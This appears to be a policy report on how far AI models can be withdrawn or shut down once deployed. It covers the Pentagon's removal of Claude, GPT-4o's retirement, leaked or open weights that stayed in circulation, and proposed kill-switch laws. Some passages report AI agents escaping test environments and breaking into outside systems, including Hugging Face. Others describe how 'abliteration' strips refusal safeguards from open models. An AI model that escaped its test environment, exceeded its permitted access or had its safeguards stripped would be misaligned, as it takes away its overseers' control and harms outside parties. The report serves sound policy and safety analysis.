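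Users' habits are harder to change on a schedule. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A hurried replacement could therefore cause new errors, although she described the military's Claude as more like a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons.

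People can stop using a model before they have replaced it, though. An investor at J2 Ventures said that ten of its companies had already "backed off" Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, published within about a week of Trump's order. These start-ups probably had fewer systems to rebuild, and many of them depended on large defence contracts. Some Pentagon staff also stopped using Claude to search data and went back to doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel, which made them less productive.

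The Pentagon allowed six months to replace Claude in an orderly way, so the length of the phase-out doesn't show how quickly the department could have stopped using Claude if it had been willing to work without it.

### Betting on a settlement

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors were deciding whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

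Waiting to replace Claude was sensible from the agency's point of view. Suppose the replacement costs $1 million and managers see a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline. Waiting saves the agency $400,000 on average, provided it can still finish in time if there is no settlement. But if every agency waits, they all start late and need the same reviewers at once.

Some users also thought the order was wrong. One IT contractor said that career IT staff hated it because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said that people were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. These remarks came anonymously from people willing to complain to a reporter, so they are evidence that some users objected, but not of how many.

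Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked much of the blacklisting, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law, so the removal continued. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation in her case was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

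The government was also divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist on 3 September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such mixed signals make it more reasonable for a user to wait.

### What had gone by the deadline

The Pentagon narrowly missed its 180-day limit. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago".

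Two weeks earlier, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* had reported that 90% of Anthropic's products had been removed. Either little more was removed in those two weeks, or the two figures measure different things. Neither report explains what its percentage measures, and 90% of products could account for much more or much less than 90% of use.

By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). No outside body seems to have checked either claim, and both the Pentagon and Palantir had reason to describe the change as a success.

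Even so, the result is better than the March warnings suggested. If certifying each replacement had taken 12 to 18 months, most of the work could not have moved by September. Perhaps the department sped up its reviews, or the estimate applied only to the hardest cases. Maven was one of the most deeply integrated systems, yet it was finished well before the rest, so priority seems to have mattered more than technical difficulty. The Air Force's research laboratory also told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

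Michael said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the limits of the military's own AI platform, such as having no way to build agents. But the example also shows that staff can still use a model elsewhere after their organisation removes it from its computers.

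On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including review by the full court (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The designation stayed in force, but the defence company Palantir was still working with Anthropic in November (Constantin, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, 2026).

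### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI hosted GPT-4o itself, so it could remove the model from ChatGPT without anyone's help. It did so on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users objected at once. Within about a day Sam Altman said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and they had it within days. Altman later wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

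OpenAI gave two reasons for the reversal. Some paying users had told the company that they needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Pentagon faced the first problem on a larger scale. The second is harder to solve with a technically better model. A programmer can test whether a replacement writes working code, but that replacement may not satisfy someone who talks to GPT-4o every evening and has become attached to it.

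The protest worked partly because OpenAI had little reason to refuse. It had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and many of the people complaining were paying customers. Restoring access was also easy, since the control channel that let OpenAI remove the model in a day also let it bring the model back almost as quickly.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had given newer models more warmth and more ways to adjust their tone.

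That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, because 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the figure doesn't count those who would have. Still, the six months between the two removals probably made the second one easier by giving people who were willing to switch time to do so.

The February retirement also removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API at the time. That was reasonable for tidying up a product, but a company stopping a dangerous model would have to end all access to it.

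### Whether a grave danger would change this

Neither case shows how people would respond to strong evidence that a model was dangerous. The Pentagon's dispute was over what Anthropic would let the military do with Claude, and soldiers kept using the model during a war. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people used it.

Good evidence of danger would probably stop most people from deliberately waiting. The agency that hoped for a settlement could save money by waiting only because it saw no harm in using Claude for a few more months. Car owners responded when the danger was clear, as they did with the Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning.

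But those drivers were protecting themselves. If a model that helps strangers build weapons is removed, a hospital that uses it to write letters loses a useful tool and notices little benefit. Its staff have also had months of good experience with the model, while the warning comes from people they have never met. If the evidence is secret, as it largely was when the government acted against Fable 5, they have to take the warning on trust. Many such users would then ask for an exemption, and some would have a good case. If a regulator grants too many exemptions, the model keeps running in the places that use it most.

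GPT-4o is weak evidence that users can stay attached to a model despite warnings about it. When OpenAI retired it, some users were still campaigning to keep it, even though families had sued the company over suicides they linked to the model. But the lawsuits alleged harm to vulnerable people, and users who felt helped by GPT-4o could reasonably think the allegations did not apply to them.

Evidence of danger would also not make a replacement ready sooner. Officials could waive some reviews, but Palantir's engineers would still have had to rebuild parts of Maven. In an emergency, an organisation would have to either work without the model for a time or leave it on. Working without it is much easier for an organisation that has kept a manual method.

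### Preparing for removal

Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. The department now uses several. A second model shortens removal most if staff have already tested it on their real work and reviewers have approved it. In the hypothetical department with 200 tools, approving substitutes in advance for the 20 most important would take eight working days. Those 20 could then change models on the day of an order, while the other 180 would have to wait.

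A substitute model helps less if it has the same fault, so a hospital or bank still needs a way to do its most urgent work without either model.

Organisations also need to know where they use a model. After the dispute began, the Pentagon had to order its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic. A list kept up to date from the start would have made that order unnecessary and shown which systems could simply be switched off. Keeping prompts and data separate from any one model also helps, because engineers can then test them with another.

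Contracts can settle other disputes early. A suspension clause could specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, how fast the customer must comply, which services may continue for a limited time and who pays. Payment matters because a customer who bears the whole cost of losing a model has a strong reason to fight the order. Samsung gave refunds for the Note 7 and got most of the phones back.

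The Pentagon case shows why such a clause would be hard to negotiate with some customers. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael wrote of "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic replied in court that it had no remote kill switch. This did not reassure the majority, because the company shapes how each new version behaves and the military can't keep using an old one forever. The majority held that a company could be a supply-chain risk even if its motives were good. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

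Under the majority's reading, an AI company that builds an emergency stop into its product may give a military customer a reason to exclude it. The customer's fear is reasonable, because a model that stops during an operation could get people killed. A contract clause that lists the grounds for a stop and requires a tested fallback would reduce that risk and would probably be easier to accept than an unwritten power to switch the model off.

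All of this applies only where a provider or employer can eventually end access. OpenAI could ignore the second protest because GPT-4o's users had no copy of the model to run themselves.

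## Model weights that were withdrawn after release

A developer can't switch off copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. Since 2023 several developers have tried to withdraw weights they had released or lost control of, and each time other people went on offering copies. A withdrawal can still reduce how many people use a model, especially a very large one that needs expensive computers. Whether that is enough to prevent harm depends on how many users it takes to cause it.

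### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded copy

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, offline if the user prefers, so the developer can't send it a stop command. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do after release, such as monitoring use, limiting requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, can't guarantee that users will adopt it.

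A built-in expiry date wouldn't help much either. Adobe could put one into Flash because Flash was a program that could check the date, and even then users went back to old copies. Weights are only numbers, so users can run them with a program that ignores the expiry date.

Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and users can share them without a website. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send one another pieces of a file. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that BitTorrent's designers intended it to be beyond any one party's control.

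Users also alter the file by compressing it, merging it with another model or *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on new examples. They can publish the result under any name, so someone looking for copies can't rely on the original name or an exact match with the original file.

### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users soon put the models on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests.

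In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) alleged that all or most copies of one project infringed copyright in the same way as the original. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 linked projects. A hosting site can therefore remove many copies at once if it knows how they are related. But the notice came about two and a half weeks after the leak and covered only GitHub. No company runs BitTorrent, so Meta had nobody to send a similar notice to there. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the full model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

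Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, but it made little difference. Its researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

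A cloud company, OctoAI, was also running WizardLM-2 8x22B for customers by then. According to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep replacing it with better versions. A search for "WizardLM" could easily have missed it. Microsoft had fine-tuned WizardLM-2 from a Mistral model that anyone could still download, so most of WizardLM-2's abilities would have remained available even if every copy of it had disappeared.

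The third model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, was released in 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found child abuse images in its training data. They recommended that developers retire models trained on this data and that distribution cease "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). About eight months later, the New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, so it is unclear whether the Stanford findings prompted the removal.

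The model is still on Hugging Face under another account. Comfy-Org's archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, contains two versions of the file. One has the same *hash* (a short code calculated from a file's contents) as Runway's original, so a hosting site could find it automatically. The other stores the same model in a more compact number format and adds a short header. This changes the hash, so a search for exact copies would miss it, although it should produce nearly the same pictures.

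These cases tell us more about the effect of deleting a download page than about the effect of a determined attempt to remove a model. Microsoft and Runway took down their own pages and apparently did not pursue the copies. Meta pursued copies of its own model but could rely only on copyright law.

### Copies saved before the deadline

A case from 2025 shows how quickly users now save models they expect to lose. On 25 August, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model. On 5 September, it announced that it had removed the code after finding that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, 2025). The largest version of the model also disappeared, but a user had uploaded a copy on 4 September, according to *vibevoice-models*, a page that distributes it.

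Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model, so it probably couldn't have used copyright notices like Meta's to stop people sharing it. A developer that releases weights under an open licence gives up much of its legal power over copies as well as its technical control.

The other case concerned thousands of small image models, each designed to imitate a real person. In May 2025 the hosting site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced that it would ban them and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice helps a hospital prepare to lose a hosted model, but when weights can be downloaded, it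 also prompts other people to copy them.

Hosting sites also remove some versions of a model and leave similar ones. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The modified version's creator had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". *Abliteration* alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator still on the site a month later, and one from a different account that described itself as "built for offensive cybersecurity".

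Hugging Face did not explain the difference. Its policy forbids models designed for cyberattacks, but a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for any particular use, so a general content policy is hard to apply to it. This would matter less in an emergency, because an order could name GLM-5.3 and cover every version of it.

### How copies multiply

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the best count of re-uploads. It covers models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 such originals and 8,164 compressed versions, an average of about 2.4 per original. But other people made roughly 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 models, more than nine for each.

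At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards from models and at least 1,011 repackaged the modified models, but only 24% of the first group did both. Deleting an account that removed safeguards therefore leaves most of the repackaged copies in place.

Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed versions. Either Hugging Face or the owner has since removed one of these accounts, along with its 936 compressed models. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models remain elsewhere, but its count ended before the removal, so nobody knows how many of the 936 survive.

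Removing altered versions also achieves little while the original is available, because people can make new ones. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced the work of stripping safeguards to a single command. Before its release, producers were publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month. Over the following four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338.

These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the search results without a human check, and the researchers counted entries on Hugging Face, not distinct sets of weights. They also counted models that people wanted to share, and copies of those probably multiply faster than copies of an obscure model would. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study with a different search method, found 11,598 uncensored models on the site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Hugging Face had flagged 16.5%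 of them as breaking its content policy, which put a label on the page but did not remove the model.

Nobody seems to have measured how much downloads or use fall after a developer withdraws a model. That is the most important number for judging a withdrawal, and it would be hard to get. For instance, Comfy-Org's page for the Stable Diffusion archive does not track downloads.

### The claim that release is irreversible

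Researchers and officials largely agree that a developer can't take back open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Some of its authors work for Z.AI, which publishes open weights and has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

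If recalling a model means removing every copy, the history supports the claim that released models cannot be recalled, because no withdrawal described here came close to doing that. But a model can become much harder to use even when removing every copy is impossible.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. He also argues that bad actors would need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that a ban can apply to both.

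He is wrong that users need such a site, as the LLaMA leak showed. But his broader point has support, because most people take the easiest route. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, when Ollama was maturing, months before Heretic increased the supply of models. The timing suggests that removing a model from a few popular services would put off many users, though it doesn't prove that convenience caused the rise.

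Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need to know how to remove safeguards, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result. If hosting sites refuse to carry the altered version, the team will still have it, but fewer people will find it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also concludes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread. It adds that a developer can make use of a withdrawn model decline faster by offering a safer replacement. A replacement gives ordinary users a reason to switch, but not people who want the model because it is unsafe.

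To enforce a ban, hosting sites would need to recognise copies under other names. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model another was derived from, and developers can hide an identifying pattern, called a *watermark*, in the weights. Both methods can be defeated by someone determined, but they might still work well against the many people who re-upload a model without trying to disguise it.

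Some cloud companies could comply more easily than others. A company that offers a named model, as OctoAI did, can stop offering it in minutes. But a company that rents out computers would have to find out what its customers run on them, and some customers rent computers because they want to keep their data private.

A national ban would also have limited reach abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face's downloads. A US order could make American companies stop hosting those models, but their developers could still publish them on ModelScope, a Chinese site. MacCarthy accepts that foreign providers are the real gap in a ban and proposes cooperation with China.

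A ban would also put people who obey it at a disadvantage against attackers who ignore it. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models offered through commercial services. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that this did not work and recommends that companies prepare to run an open model on their own machines. Hugging Face completed its investigation with a Chinese model, according to Stan. Defenders who comply with a ban would lose that option.

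### What it takes to run a large model

Hardware is the other possible point of control. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds about 20% for running the model. It puts the price of Nvidia's H100, a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, at about $25,000. The following estimates apply the paper's figures to four sizes of model.

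| Parameters | Memory at 1 byte each | H100 chips | Memory at half a byte each | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 10 GB | 1 | 5 GB | 1 |
| 120 billion | 144 GB | 2 | 72 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 486 GB | 7 | 243 GB | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 | 600 GB | 8 |

The estimates are slightly low. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, Solaiman and colleagues give a minimum of eight chips at one byte per parameter, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte saves money but can make the model's answers worse.

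The largest open-weight models, such as a trillion-parameter model released by Z.AI, are now in the bottom row. Few individuals can buy 15 of these chips, or even eight, so most people who use such a model must rent computers or go through a company that hosts it. The critics are largely right about these models, because a ban that hosting companies and cloud providers obeyed would probably end most use of a trillion-parameter model. In discussing takedown requests, NTIA similarly notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

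The cost would not stop a government, a large company or a successful criminal group. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Someone planning a single attack can also use a slower machine than a company serving thousands of customers, because they can wait hours for an answer.

This control has almost no effect on smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer, and 41% of the entries that 10a Labs counted had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Such models are usually less capable, but size is an imperfect guide to danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need only one H100 at half a byte per parameter. When OpenAI tested it before its release in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons,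 according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The score shows that strong results in a dangerous subject don't always require expensive hardware, but not that someone could build a weapon with the model's help.

The barrier also falls over time. If the hardware needed for a given level of ability halved in price every year, a system that costs $200,000 today would cost $25,000 in three years. Developers train small models to imitate large ones, so users may get similar abilities without running the original. A ban enforced through hardware is therefore most effective soon after release, and anyone who kept the file can wait for cheaper computers.

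### Fewer users or no copies at all

Reducing the number of users is enough to reduce harms that add up user by user, such as fake sexual images or spam. But the harm may fall by less than the number of users, because people who misuse a model have more reason to keep it. Suppose a million people use a model, 1,000 of them for fraud, and a ban persuades 95% of the honest users but only 40% of the fraudsters to stop. The total number of users falls by about 95%, but 600 of the 1,000 fraudsters carry on.

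Cyberattacks are an intermediate case, because delay can be almost as useful as removal. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Those attacks stop working once software companies repair the flaws and users install the repairs. If a withdrawal keeps the model from most criminals for three months, defenders can use that time to make the repairs. They would also need to prepare for the next model, since open-weight models have been about six months to a year behind the best closed ones.

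For a weapon that could kill millions, reducing the number of users is not enough. Suppose five groups have the skill and desire to build one with a model's help, and a ban has an independent 50% chance of stopping each group. The chance that it stops all five is 3%. If it had a 90% chance of stopping each group, that figure would rise to 59%. Such a ban would be worth having, but the danger would remain. The same would apply to a model that could copy itself and act without human help, because one running copy could restart the problem. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence yet that open release makes it worse.

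### Releasing in stages

If fixing a danger would require removing every copy of a model, the developer has to deal with it before releasing the weights. One way is to release the model in stages and publish the weights last, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, and then more people got access, including through Z.AI's own service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. During the hosted stages, Z.AI could have switched the model off or returned to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

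Problems can come to light while a model is available only as a hosted service, before its weights are published. A testing company's setup error let Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's systems. MacCarthy recounts that Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had opened the hosted model to the public. If Meta had published the weights on the day it opened the hosted model, people could have been running their own copies for weeks before they heard of the problem. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version.

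Each stage has to limit access to the model without handing over the weights. LLaMA's release was also staged in a sense, since it was limited to approved researchers, but they received the weights, and a single leak ended the restriction.

Developers could also keep part of the model on their own servers, so that users hold an incomplete copy. Casper and colleagues note that every answer then requires communication between the user's computer and the developer's, which slows the model down, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Nobody yet knows how large the hidden part of a leading model would have to be to prevent reconstruction.

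Staged release is useful only if the tests cover what users will do with the weights. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. A developer would have learned little about that version by testing the intact model. Developers should therefore remove the safeguards themselves before release and test what the model can do without them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes.

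### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most safeguards teach a model to refuse requests about things it has already learned. Users can easily undo this training, sometimes with a few dozen examples and a few minutes of work, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Developers can intervene earlier by filtering dangerous material, such as detailed texts on making biological weapons, out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning can't simply bring it back.

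In a study by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. Filtering barely reduced the model's other abilities and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. One test on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that it works best for whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for general behaviour such as producing insults. Computer security is particularly difficult because the knowledge needed to repair a flaw usually overlaps with the knowledge needed to exploit it. Removing that knowledge would make open models less useful to the defenders who now depend on them.

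Someone can also put the missing knowledge back. In the same study, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answers. Fine-tuning a model for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle is finding the right training material. That might stop an amateur who doesn't know which papers matter, but probably not an expert.

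## Emergency plans and legal powers to halt AI models

Companies and governments have written many plans for dangerous AI models, but most cover whether to release a model, not how to stop one already in use. The EU can require a model to be recalled, and Chinese regulators can suspend a company's AI service. The United States had to use export rules to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, and at the end of November Congress was still considering several shutdown bills. None of these powers reaches copies that people have already downloaded.

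### Settling the decision in advance

O'Brien and colleagues used the term *deployment corrections* in 2023 for the steps a developer can take to restrict a model after release. These range in severity from blocking a single user to shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the computers that run it, or destroying the model itself. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that a developer needs thresholds and continuous logs to use these measures.

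The 2023 scheme has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation involves the most decisions. The developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, agrees with customers on what they will use if the model is restricted, and writes down who may order each restriction. It also decides which events will trigger a response. In one example, evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers then keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous one until the developer has fixed the problem.

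Some dangers arise too quickly for staff to discuss them first. If a model is about to give a user instructions for making a pathogen, a filter has to block the answer automatically, because the harm may be done once the user has read it. But automatic triggers work only for dangers that someone foresaw, so staff also need a way to stop a model when no threshold has been met. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to halt the line. Amazon gives its customer-service staff a similar power to withdraw a faulty product from sale. Such a power might have helped at Cruise, whose fleet kept driving while more than 100 employees knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

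Exemptions for important customers can also be dangerous. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past the filters of a more capable hosted model. The company considers keeping the hosted model available to approved customers, but cuts them off too because the attackers might break into their accounts. A hospital therefore needs good security, as well as a good reason, to be on an emergency list.

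The real examples in O'Brien and colleagues' paper come from a time when few people depended on these models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once many other products relied on them. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then restored it after customers complained. This suggests the worry was justified, although OpenAI had no danger to weigh against the complaints.

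### What companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight for halting its development. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta promises to stop developing a model if the model reaches the company's critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the danger.

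These promises can make an emergency stop unnecessary, as when OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. They are less useful if a company discovers the danger a month after release, when businesses and hospitals may already depend on the model. Nine policies set times for testing models, and companies typically test after release as well as before. If a test after release has a bad result, the company still has to decide how much of the service to stop and how quickly.

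The nine headings under which METR compares companies' policies don't include shutdown drills or target times for switching off a released model. Companies may rehearse in private, and some have probably revised their policies since. But a published target, such as ending access through every route within an hour of the decision, would let outsiders judge whether a company was prepared. California already gives robotaxi companies two minutes to direct their cars out of an emergency area. The best public figure for a leading AI model is the three and a half to five hours it took to withdraw Fable 5, which included time spent arguing with officials.

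A drill could start with a model that few people use. The company would order a stop without warning its engineers, time how long each route to the model takes to shut off, and then query the model through every cloud partner to check that it has stopped. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a guide for companies' risk officers, recommends recording who can disable each system, how long it takes and what else breaks. It also recommends a discussion exercise first, then a live drill where feasible.

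### Finding out whose model it is

A company that can stop its model within minutes may still not know that it needs to. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as involved, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agent had been taking part in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and used a model that the company had not yet released.

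These are the dates of public statements, and OpenAI may have known somewhat earlier. But the intrusion began before Hugging Face disclosed it, so the full delay was probably about a week. OpenAI was running both the models and the test, which should have made the connection unusually easy to find. If a customer had been running the agent, OpenAI would have had to pick it out from a huge amount of ordinary use. A regulator would have had even more difficulty, because it could not have known which company to send an order to.

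Incident-reporting laws help only once a company knows it has an incident to report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. None of these deadlines would have helped OpenAI learn sooner that the agent was its own, but better logs of what test agents do outside their test environment might have.

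Escapes from test environments may be common. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Such a request is close to an order, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

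The Commission's power under Article 93 is broad because it can act before anyone has been hurt, but it may not be quick. The article sets no deadline in hours and lets the Commission begin with a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission may also want to evaluate the model first, which could take weeks if the provider disputes the results. By contrast, EASA gave airlines less than 32 hours to deal with the A320 software.

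Article 93 uses the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" for models, while Article 3 defines them for AI systems. The definition of recall covers measures "aiming to" get a system back or disable it, so the provider of an open-weight model might satisfy the law by making a serious attempt that fails. It could write to known users and ask hosting sites to remove the files, but thousands of copies could still be running.

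### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off one user or all users, and shut the model down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists slowing a model down among the required abilities. The bill calls this range of measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", using the language of the 2023 paper.

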